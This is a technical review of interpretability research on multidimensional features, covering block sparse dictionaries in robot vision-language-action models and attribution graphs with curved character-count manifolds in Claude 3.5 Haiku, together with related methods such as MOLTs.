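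They also trained BSFs to prioritize errors that affect the robot's actions. Let $g$ be the gradient of the actions' log-probability with respect to the activation, and let $e$ be the reconstruction error, both written as row vectors. To first order, the error changes the log-probability by $e g^\top$. Averaging the square over many inputs gives

$$e\,\hat F\,e^\top, \qquad \hat F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g_n^\top g_n ,$$

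where $\hat F$ is called the empirical Fisher matrix. The training loss divides $\hat F$ by its mean eigenvalue and adds 0.25 times the ordinary squared error. An error in a direction with no effect on the actions therefore costs 0.25 per unit of squared length, compared with 1.25 in a direction of average importance. These Fisher BSFs explained less of the variance but preserved the action probabilities better.

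For blocks of size 16, the average stable rank was about 5.3, higher than the two to four that Fel and colleagues found in DINOv3. Some features may therefore need more than the three dimensions the researchers allowed in their other experiments.

Two further tests did match the number of active coordinates. Removing a block changed the predicted hand position more than removing an SAE latent did. The best single block also predicted ten variables, including hand position, gripper state and progress through the episode, better than the best single latent, especially in the middle and later layers. But both tests compare a block of three coordinates with a single latent. Removing three directions should usually have a larger effect than removing one, and a probe with three inputs has an advantage. Comparing each block with three related SAE latents would have been a closer match.

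### What the coordinates of a block track

One block in layer 7 of π0.5 follows the position of the robot's hand. The researchers plotted the block's three coordinates over a single episode, coloring the points by the hand's horizontal and vertical position, and found that the coordinates changed as the hand moved. π0.5 receives joint angles, not the hand's position, so it would have to compute that position from several angles. The block is active mainly at otherwise unused image positions near the robot's base, which the researchers interpret as a place where the model stores information.

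The evidence for this block is visual and comes from one episode, in which quantities such as joint angles and elapsed time also vary smoothly as the hand moves. A block that tracked one of these instead of position could produce a similar picture. A stronger test would compare episodes in which the hand reaches the same place at different times and from different directions.

Grant and colleagues give a reason to take this concern seriously. They recorded activations from π0.5's movement-generating module during one task and inserted them while the model performed another. The robot followed the first task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, even though the objects in view were different. In 50 trials on a real arm, they moved the target object 10 to 15 centimeters after recording, and the gripper closed at the old location every time. π0.5 therefore uses something tied to absolute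 positions, but it may be a remembered path rather than a general map of space.

Another block, in layer 13 of MolmoAct2, forms an X. Position in the X reflects how far the gripper is open and which side of the gripper an image patch shows. The SAE covers the X with two latents, one for each side of the gripper. The researchers consider it an advantage of the BSF that one block contains both views. But under Engels and colleagues' definition, two crossing lines are a mixture if no patch shows both sides, so the SAE's two latents may be just as natural a description.

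Other blocks combine different types of input. One in π0.5 responds to containers in both camera views and in the written instruction, and words for different containers fall in different parts of the block.

### Redirecting the robot

For the steering experiments, the researchers placed two objects at opposite ends of a table and told MolmoAct2 to pick up one of them. They then changed internal features to make it reach for the other. They intervened in three places:

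- At the noun in the instruction, in layer 3, they changed which object the model was looking for.
- At 63 image positions covering the table, in layer 7, they changed where it perceived the objects.
- At a token from which the model reads out its action, in layer 23, they changed the target location.

At each place, replacing the full activations with those for the other object (activation patching) redirected the reach. An automated search then added BSF blocks or SAE latents until they reproduced at least 75% of this effect, and removed any that were unnecessary.

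The researchers tested the selected features under conditions not used in the search. Let $p$ be the change that patching makes to the endpoint of the predicted movement, and $s$ the change that steering makes. Recovery, as a percentage, is

$$R = 100 \times \frac{s \cdot p}{p \cdot p}.$$

A recovery of 100% means that steering moved the endpoint as far in the intended direction as patching did. Movement perpendicular to that direction does not affect the score. If patching moves the endpoint 10 centimeters left and steering moves it 8 centimeters left and 6 forward, recovery is 80%.

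The results cover 52 combinations of scene and instruction, with six random seeds each. The BSFs have three times as many coordinates as blocks.

| Intervention | Method | Units changed | Coordinates | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | BSF | 2.15 | 6.5 | 83.8 |
| | Fisher BSF | 2.56 | 7.7 | 78.9 |
| | SAE | 3.50 | 3.5 | 81.9 |
| Image | BSF | 20.40 | 61.2 | 84.6 |
| | Fisher BSF | 16.33 | 49.0 | 88.3 |
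| | SAE | 36.25 | 36.3 | 97.3 |
| Target location | BSF | 1.00 | 3.0 | 99.7 |
| | Fisher BSF | 1.08 | 3.2 | 83.9 |
| | SAE | 1.00 | 1.0 | 98.2 |

The search succeeded in all but two cases, both for the Fisher BSF at the noun. BSFs needed fewer units for the noun and image interventions, but SAEs changed fewer coordinates at all three places. On images, the SAE also transferred clearly better to the held-out conditions.

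The target-location test provides little evidence about multidimensional features. The objects were always at opposite ends of the table, so the model only had to switch between two sides, and one direction was enough for that. Sending the hand to many points on the table would test whether the block's other dimensions are useful.

These tests measured only the first predicted movements. The researchers ran complete episodes only for the noun intervention, using the instruction "pick up the [noun] and put it in the basket". They tested three pairs of objects in both directions, with ten trials per direction, and moved the objects and basket between trials.

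| Outcome | SAE | BSF |
|---|---|---|
| Went for the other object | 53 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Grasped it | 50 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| Put it in the basket | 45 of 60 | 56 of 60 |

This is the best evidence in the study that BSFs improve control. The BSF completed more trials in all six directions, by between one and four trials out of ten. The SAE did worst at redirecting the robot from a towel to a computer mouse, completing four trials compared with the BSF's eight. The 60 trials test only six sets of features per method, so the advantage might differ with other objects. The BSF also changed about seven coordinates on average, compared with 2.5 for the SAE, and the study does not show how an SAE would have done if it had changed seven latents.

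The noun intervention replaces part of one word's representation with that of another, so typing the other word would presumably have a similar effect. It tests whether the features carry the object's identity, which is categorical. It does not test whether a smooth path through a block produces a smooth change in movement. The researchers did not run complete episodes with the image and target-location interventions, which would have to track objects in the image and adapt as the robot moved.

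### Removing a behavior through the training data

The researchers also used a block to find the training examples that teach a particular behavior. When π0.5 misses an object, it often reopens its gripper and tries again. A block in layer 9 responded to this recovery. In recordings of the researchers' own robot, the block was active at 56 of 81 moments they had labeled as recovery and at none of 25 moments of successful grasping.

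They then searched DROID for periods when the block was strongly active across many tokens. This flagged periods in 4,866 of 74,604 episodes, and the median period lasted 1.1 seconds. They fine-tuned π0.5's base model on DROID but ignored the training loss for any sequence of 16 actions that overlapped a flagged period. This masked 1.38% of the action tokens and left the images unchanged.

For comparison, they trained other models with a similar amount of masking but chose the masked periods differently. One method masked periods at random. Difference of means searched for activations along the direction separating recovery from other moments, and nearest neighbors searched for activations similar to labeled recoveries. An influence method used gradients to estimate which training examples most affected recovery.

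To test recovery, the researchers closed the gripper by hand just before a grasp and timed how long the robot took to reopen it. They also measured success on 20 ordinary pick-and-place trials.

| Choice of masked data | Time to reopen (s) | Ordinary success (%) | Time to finish (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 | 90 | 12.13 |
| Random | 4.34 | 100 | 10.15 |
| Difference of means | 5.01 | 65 | 17.49 |
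| Nearest neighbors | 3.45 | 100 | 12.82 |
| Influence | 5.74 | 100 | 11.12 |
| BSF block | 12.93 | 100 | 11.79 |

Masking with the block delayed recovery far more than any alternative, without reducing success on the ordinary task. These reopening times are averages over 15 trials, but elsewhere the paper describes five trials in which the time rose from 1.89 to 14.25 seconds. The increase is about fourfold in the 15-trial averages and more than sevenfold in the five trials. In both accounts, the robot still reopened its gripper eventually. The researchers trained one model per method with the same random seed, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs.

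The experiment is good evidence that the block identifies data relevant to recovery, but it does not show that the block needed three dimensions. The researchers selected data by a single number, the length of the block's coordinate vector, and did not try selecting it with the SAE latents that tile the block. The difference-of-means and nearest-neighbor methods used activations averaged over tokens, while the BSF worked on separate tokens, so part of the BSF's advantage may come from avoiding that averaging.

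## Counting characters in a line: an attribution graph joined to a geometric account

A dictionary of directions or blocks describes what an activation contains, but not how the network computes one feature from another. Researchers at Anthropic trace this computation with attribution graphs, which show how the latents active on a single prompt influence one another and the output. In October 2025, they combined such a graph with a geometric description of several curved features to study how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts the end of a line of text.

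### Building an attribution graph

The main components of language models of this kind are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each position. Both add their output to a running activation.

The method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe replaces the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder has sparse latents like an SAE's, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of rebuilding the input. In the cross-layer version, each latent reads the activation at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

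$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

The replacement model is the language model with its MLPs swapped out. The largest version for an 18-layer test model was tested on prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, and it predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of them.

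To study a single prompt, the researchers make three further changes:

1. They add back the transcoder's error at every layer and position.
2. They freeze the attention patterns, so each head attends to the same positions, with the same strength, as in the original model.
3. They freeze the factors that normalize the size of activations.

The output now matches the original exactly, and the only remaining nonlinearities are the latents' own activation functions. The input to each latent is therefore a sum of separate contributions. Latent $s$ contributes

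$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

to latent $t$, where $a_s$ is its activity and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear paths between them. If two latents with activities of 2 and 1 have weights of 0.6 and −0.3 to a third, they contribute 1.2 and −0.3, for a total of 0.9.

These contributions are the edges of the graph. The nodes are active latents, input tokens, error terms and possible outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph, which typically removes 90% of the nodes and reduces the behavior explained by 20%.

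The error terms guarantee the exact match, so it is not evidence that the graph is right. The researchers therefore changed the activity of individual latents in the original model and checked whether other latents responded as the graph predicts. The responses generally agreed with the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations. The graph cannot explain the error terms, because they have no incoming edges.

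Freezing attention leaves out something more important for counting characters. The graph shows what information a head moved, but not why the head attended to that position. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap. A head scores each earlier position by combining the activation there, $x_k$, with the activation at the current position, $x_q$. If both activations are approximately sums of latents, the score splits into pairs:

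$$x_q^\top W x_k \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j\; d_i^\top W d_j .$$

Here $W$ belongs to the head, $i$ runs over the latents at the current position, and $j$ runs over those at the earlier one. The full formula also has bias and error terms. The formula explains each score separately, but a head's attention depends on how the scores of all positions compare, and comparing them still takes manual inspection.

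### From token lengths to a character count

Source code, emails and scanned articles often have lines of limited width. A language model receives tokens without labels for their lengths, so it has to work out how full a line is. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses a main example in which the earlier lines suggest a limit of 50 characters. The current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", needs nine more including the space, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit.

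The researchers also wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability. Their attribution graph used a 10-million-latent crosscoder, a relative of the SAE whose latents can span several layers. In the graph, latents for the current position and the previous line's width activated latents for the distance to the limit. These distance latents combined with latents for the planned next word to predict a newline.

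The first step uses token lengths, which the model's embeddings already contain. When averaged by length, the embeddings of tokens with 1 to 14 characters form a rough circle with a ripple in a third dimension.

One attention head could in principle add these lengths up. Suppose it attends entirely to the last newline by default, and each later token takes 5% of its attention. It outputs nothing for the newline. For every other token, it outputs a vector in the same direction, with a norm equal to the token's character count. After tokens of 5, 3 and 8 characters, the output has norm 0.05 × (5 + 3 + 8) = 0.8, which is proportional to the total of 16 characters. But this head would have no attention left to allocate after 20 tokens, and it would represent every count along a single direction.

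Claude 3.5 Haiku instead divides the work among several heads. One head in the first layer attends to the newline for about four tokens, and during this time its output favors counts of 5 to 20. It then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens, and its output favors counts of about 40, with a correction if the recent tokens are unusually long or short. Other heads switch at different distances. The output of each first-layer head lies almost along a line, but the sum of their outputs is a curve. Five of these heads together predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

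### Ten latents along a curve

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve that is intrinsically one-dimensional but bends through about six dimensions, with six principal components explaining 95% of the variance. A linear probe after the second layer predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but this accuracy alone does not show that the model stores the count along one direction.

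Ten latents cover this curve. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count grows. Two or three neighboring latents are active at a time, and their relative strengths indicate where the count falls between them. Reconstructing the activations from these ten latents alone gave nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the decoder directions.

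This case is also evidence on whether larger dictionaries waste latents on manifolds. Gurnee and colleagues compared dictionaries of three sizes and found that the latents covered similar ranges in each, so the larger ones did not tile the curve more finely. Some latents did split according to another variable. Of three latents active at roughly the same counts, one responded at all line widths, one responded more strongly on wide lines, and one responded more strongly at positions close to the limit. They suspect that the start of the line anchors the tiling. If so, the result may not extend to closed curves such as circles, which have no starting point.

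The curve has ripples because it has to keep many counts apart in few dimensions. Ideally, each count would have a vector similar to those of its neighbors and perpendicular to all others, but this would take far more than six dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues worked out the best compromise for points around a circle, which keeps only the strongest waves in a Fourier series. With five dimensions and waves of equal strength, the similarity between two points separated by angle $\delta$ is

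$$s(\delta) = \tfrac15\,(1 + 2\cos\delta + 2\cos 2\delta).$$

| Separation | 0° | 72° | 108° | 144° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |

The similarity falls below zero and then rises again, a pattern called ringing. The same pattern appears in the average activations, the probes trained to predict the count, and the decoder directions. This supports Olah's suspicion about why networks bend manifolds through extra dimensions. It also means similar decoder directions do not always belong to neighboring counts.

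The researchers used two interventions to test whether the model uses the curve. In the first, they removed the curve's subspace from an early layer and compared this with removing a random subspace of the same dimension. Removing the curve's subspace had a large effect on the model's loss only when the next token was a newline. In general, such a subspace could also contain other features, but the researchers think this is less likely here because the character count is active almost all the time.

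In the second test, they replaced the count in the aluminum prompt with another count $c$:

$$x' = x - \mu_{42} + \mu_c ,$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average activation at that count. They did this in three early layers at the last two tokens. Replacing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Position along the curve therefore affects the output over a range of values, whereas Gupta and colleagues found that moving halfway between two weekdays had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. The replacement test used only one prompt, however, and the averages were for whole numbers of characters.

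### Rotating one curve against another

The model computes how much room is left by comparing the current count with the line width. It represents the width at newline tokens, on a second curve with its own latents. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads then make the comparison through their attention scores.

A simplified version with flat circles shows how this works. Place count $i$ at an angle of $2i$ degrees on one circle and width $k$ at $2k$ degrees on another. If a head lines up the circles and takes the dot product, the score is greatest when $i = k$, which is too late to warn of the end of the line. But if the head first rotates the count by 16 degrees, or eight characters, the score becomes

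$$\cos\big(2^\circ \times (k - i - 8)\big),$$

which is greatest with eight characters left, whatever the width. If each quantity were a single number, the head could only multiply them, apart from scaling and shifting:

| Count | Width | Characters left | Product of the two numbers | Score after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 50 | 8 | 2,100 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 50 | 40 | 500 | 0.44 |
| 82 | 90 | 8 | 7,380 | 1.00 |
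| 50 | 90 | 40 | 4,500 | 0.44 |

The product is larger with 40 characters left on the wide line than with 8 left on the narrow one, so no threshold on it can detect the boundary. A circle solves this because rotation turns the difference between two positions into an angle.

A flat circle still makes the comparison imprecise, because moving five characters away from the best match lowers the score only from 1 to 0.985. If another pair of coordinates turns five times as fast, its part of the score falls to 0.64 over the same distance. The extra bends in the real curve can therefore make the comparison more precise. They also produce weaker peaks at the wrong distances, but the softmax function, which converts scores into attention, suppresses these peaks.

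The weights of the real heads fit this account. Before a boundary head transforms them, the probe directions for matching counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterward, the similarity approaches 1, with each count aligned to a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such structure. A linear map can slide a curve along itself if the curve is built from Fourier waves, but not every rippled curve has this property. On the real count curve, Fourier components explain at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components.

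A single boundary head cannot distinguish all the relevant distances to the end of the line. The first of the three heads examined responds similarly with 5 and 17 characters left. The other two use different offsets, so the output of one varies most between 10 and 20 characters left and that of the other between 5 and 15. Together, the three outputs form a curve in two dimensions that separates all the relevant distances. Removing this two-dimensional subspace again affected the loss mainly at newlines, and substituting another distance changed the newline prediction in the aluminum prompt.

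### Comparing the space left with the next word

The last step compares the number of characters left, $i$, with the length of the next word, $j$. The word fits if $j \le i$. If the two numbers lie along perpendicular directions, each pair $(i, j)$ is a separate point, and the line $j = i$ separates the words that fit from those that do not. If they were added along the same direction, the model could not distinguish $(7, 3)$, where the word fits, from $(3, 7)$, where it does not, because both add up to 10.

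Gurnee and colleagues found roughly this arrangement about 90% of the way through the model. They averaged activations for each distance and each word length from 1 to 15, and the two sets of averages lay in perpendicular subspaces and were only moderately curved. A flat boundary therefore separates line breaks from non-breaks. On real text, this boundary had an AUC of 0.91, meaning that it ranked a randomly chosen line break above a randomly chosen non-break 91% of the time.

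Some of the remaining error comes from using only three dimensions, and some from the model's uncertainty about the next word. The researchers used the actual next word to compute the averages, although the model has to predict it. This result is correlational, unlike the tests of the character count and the distance to the limit. The researchers say the model must do something more complex for words of several tokens.

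The attribution graph describes the same step with individual latents. The most influential latent in the aluminum graph is active when the next word would exceed the limit. Its two strongest inputs are a latent for saying "aluminum" and one for the approaching boundary. Other latents suppress a line break when the next word just fits.

### Misleading the count

If the model counts characters by attending to the previous newline, text that diverts this attention should disrupt the count. The researchers found that some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", a separator in git diffs, which list changes to code. In a diff, counting may need to start at this separator instead of at the newline.

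Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line length. The heads attended partly to the inserted characters, and a newline was no longer the model's top prediction. The researchers compare this to visual illusions, such as arrowheads that make a line look longer or shorter. The insertion also caused errors when the model was explicitly prompted to compare the lengths of two pieces of text.

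They then tried inserting 180 different two-character strings. Without an insertion, the probability of a newline was 0.79. Most strings reduced it moderately and left a newline as the top prediction, but a few, mostly related to code or separators, reduced it substantially. Strings that diverted more of the heads' attention tended to have larger effects.

The researchers predicted the illusion from the heads' behavior, so it is good evidence that these heads contribute to counting. But it does not support the curves over a description of the same heads in terms of separate latents, which would predict the illusion too.

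### Two descriptions of one computation

Gurnee and colleagues argue that latents and geometry are dual descriptions of the same thing. In the latent description, a count is a pattern of activity over ten latents, and a boundary head has a table of interactions between count latents and width latents. In the geometric description, a count is a point on a curve, and the head rotates the curve. If each curve has ten latents, the table has up to 100 entries for each head, and the geometric description replaces this table with a rotation.

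The two descriptions are only approximately equivalent. The latents leave some reconstruction error and produce a curve with kinks, while a smooth curve omits the line-width distinctions that some latents capture. Both descriptions can predict the model's behavior, but the geometry makes it much easier to see why a head works for every line width.

The researchers call the extra work of understanding the more fragmented description a "complexity tax". Even if every edge in an attribution graph is correct, a reader may have to study dozens of latents and their interactions to understand one simple operation. Replacing the latents with a curve reduces that work here, and the researchers suggest that other kinds of structure, such as hierarchies, might reduce it elsewhere.

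Finding the curves took a lot of manual work. The researchers first tried probes and interventions without a graph and made little progress, partly because they were looking for the wrong quantities. The latents then led them to character count and line width, but they could not tell what each latent did just by browsing text that activated it. For that, they needed synthetic text in which they knew every count. They also used these counts as labels to average the activations, fit the subspaces and train a probe for each count.

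This approach suits a variable that a program can measure for every token. It would be much harder to apply to a concept such as politeness, which nobody knows how to label on a reliable scale. Gurnee and colleagues call their work "an existence proof more than a general recipe" and ask for methods that find such structures without labels. They found similar curves for the rows and columns of tables, but again relied on known positions.

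### Transforms as units of computation

Another way to reduce the tax is to make the units of computation multidimensional. A transcoder represents addition with many specific latents, such as one for sums in which 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, propose replacing an MLP with a set of small linear maps, or transforms, of which only a few are active on any input:

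$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x .$$

The factor $\phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)$ determines whether transform $t$ is active and how strongly. The matrix $V_t$ reads several coordinates from the activation, and $U_t$ writes the transformed result. A transcoder latent writes in a fixed direction at a given layer, but a transform's output direction depends on its input. For example, one transform could rotate every point on a circle by the same angle, while a transcoder would need several latents around the circle to approximate that rotation.

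A transform resembles a SASA block, but it predicts part of an MLP's output instead of reconstructing part of an activation. Transforms therefore describe how the model computes features, but researchers still need another dictionary to describe the features themselves.

Lindsey and colleagues tested these mixtures, which they call MOLTs, on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The transforms had ranks from 32 to 512, where a transform's rank is the number of independent directions in its output. With the same number of parameters and active units, MOLTs had much lower error than transcoders. Even the smallest MOLTs did better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation.

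These comparisons count a rank-512 transform as one active unit, the same as a transcoder latent that writes in one direction, so they favor MOLTs much as counting blocks favors block dictionaries. Lindsey and colleagues also say that poor tuning may have held back the largest transcoders. On a separate 18-layer model, MOLTs matched the MLP's response to small input changes more closely than transcoders did. The researchers expected this because the number of active latents limits how many directions a transcoder can respond in.

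Lindsey and colleagues add transforms to an attribution graph by keeping SAE latents as nodes and labeling each edge with the transforms that carried it. Some labels were informative, but others were redundant, such as a "France" transform on an edge from "France" to "Paris". Many edges depended on transforms that respond to common words such as "is". They describe the results as preliminary and incomplete.

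MOLTs alone would not simplify most of the line-breaking computation. They replace MLPs, but attention heads do most of the counting and compare the count with the line width.

### Automatic graphs still use single units

By December 2026, there appeared to be no published method that automatically builds attribution graphs with manifolds or blocks as nodes. Recent work on automation instead groups one-dimensional units into "supernodes" after building the graph:

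- *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) presents a way to cluster latents that reduces the work of labeling them by hand.
- *ADAG* (2026) starts from individual MLP neurons, clusters them by their roles in the graph and generates a description of each cluster.
- *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model, GPT-5 mini, to group latents in 15 reference graphs. The grouping ignores the layer and position of each latent and the connections between latents.

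*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also applies attribution graphs to Gemma-3-4b-it, which processes both images and text. Each internal node is still a single transcoder latent, and human experts work out the final circuit.

A supernode could group all ten character-count latents under one label, which would make a graph easier to read because it would have fewer items. But it would not order the latents along a curve or show that an attention head rotates the curve, and this geometry made the line-breaking computation simple.

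In principle, blocks could be nodes in the same kind of graph. If a block has coordinates $z_s$ and decoder directions $D_s$, its contribution to the coordinates of another block is

$$E_t\, J\, D_s\, z_s ,$$

where $J$ is the frozen linear path between them and $E_t$ is the second block's encoder. The edge is then a small matrix, which could show a rotation directly. A similar matrix would describe how two blocks interact in an attention score. But this would help only if training had placed each manifold in one block, which often fails to happen even on artificial data.

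Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed attribution graphs and carried out the line-breaking study, has since changed its priorities. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team used to focus on fully decomposing models into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at other levels of abstraction. The label-free methods that Gurnee and colleagues asked for may therefore have to come from other groups.
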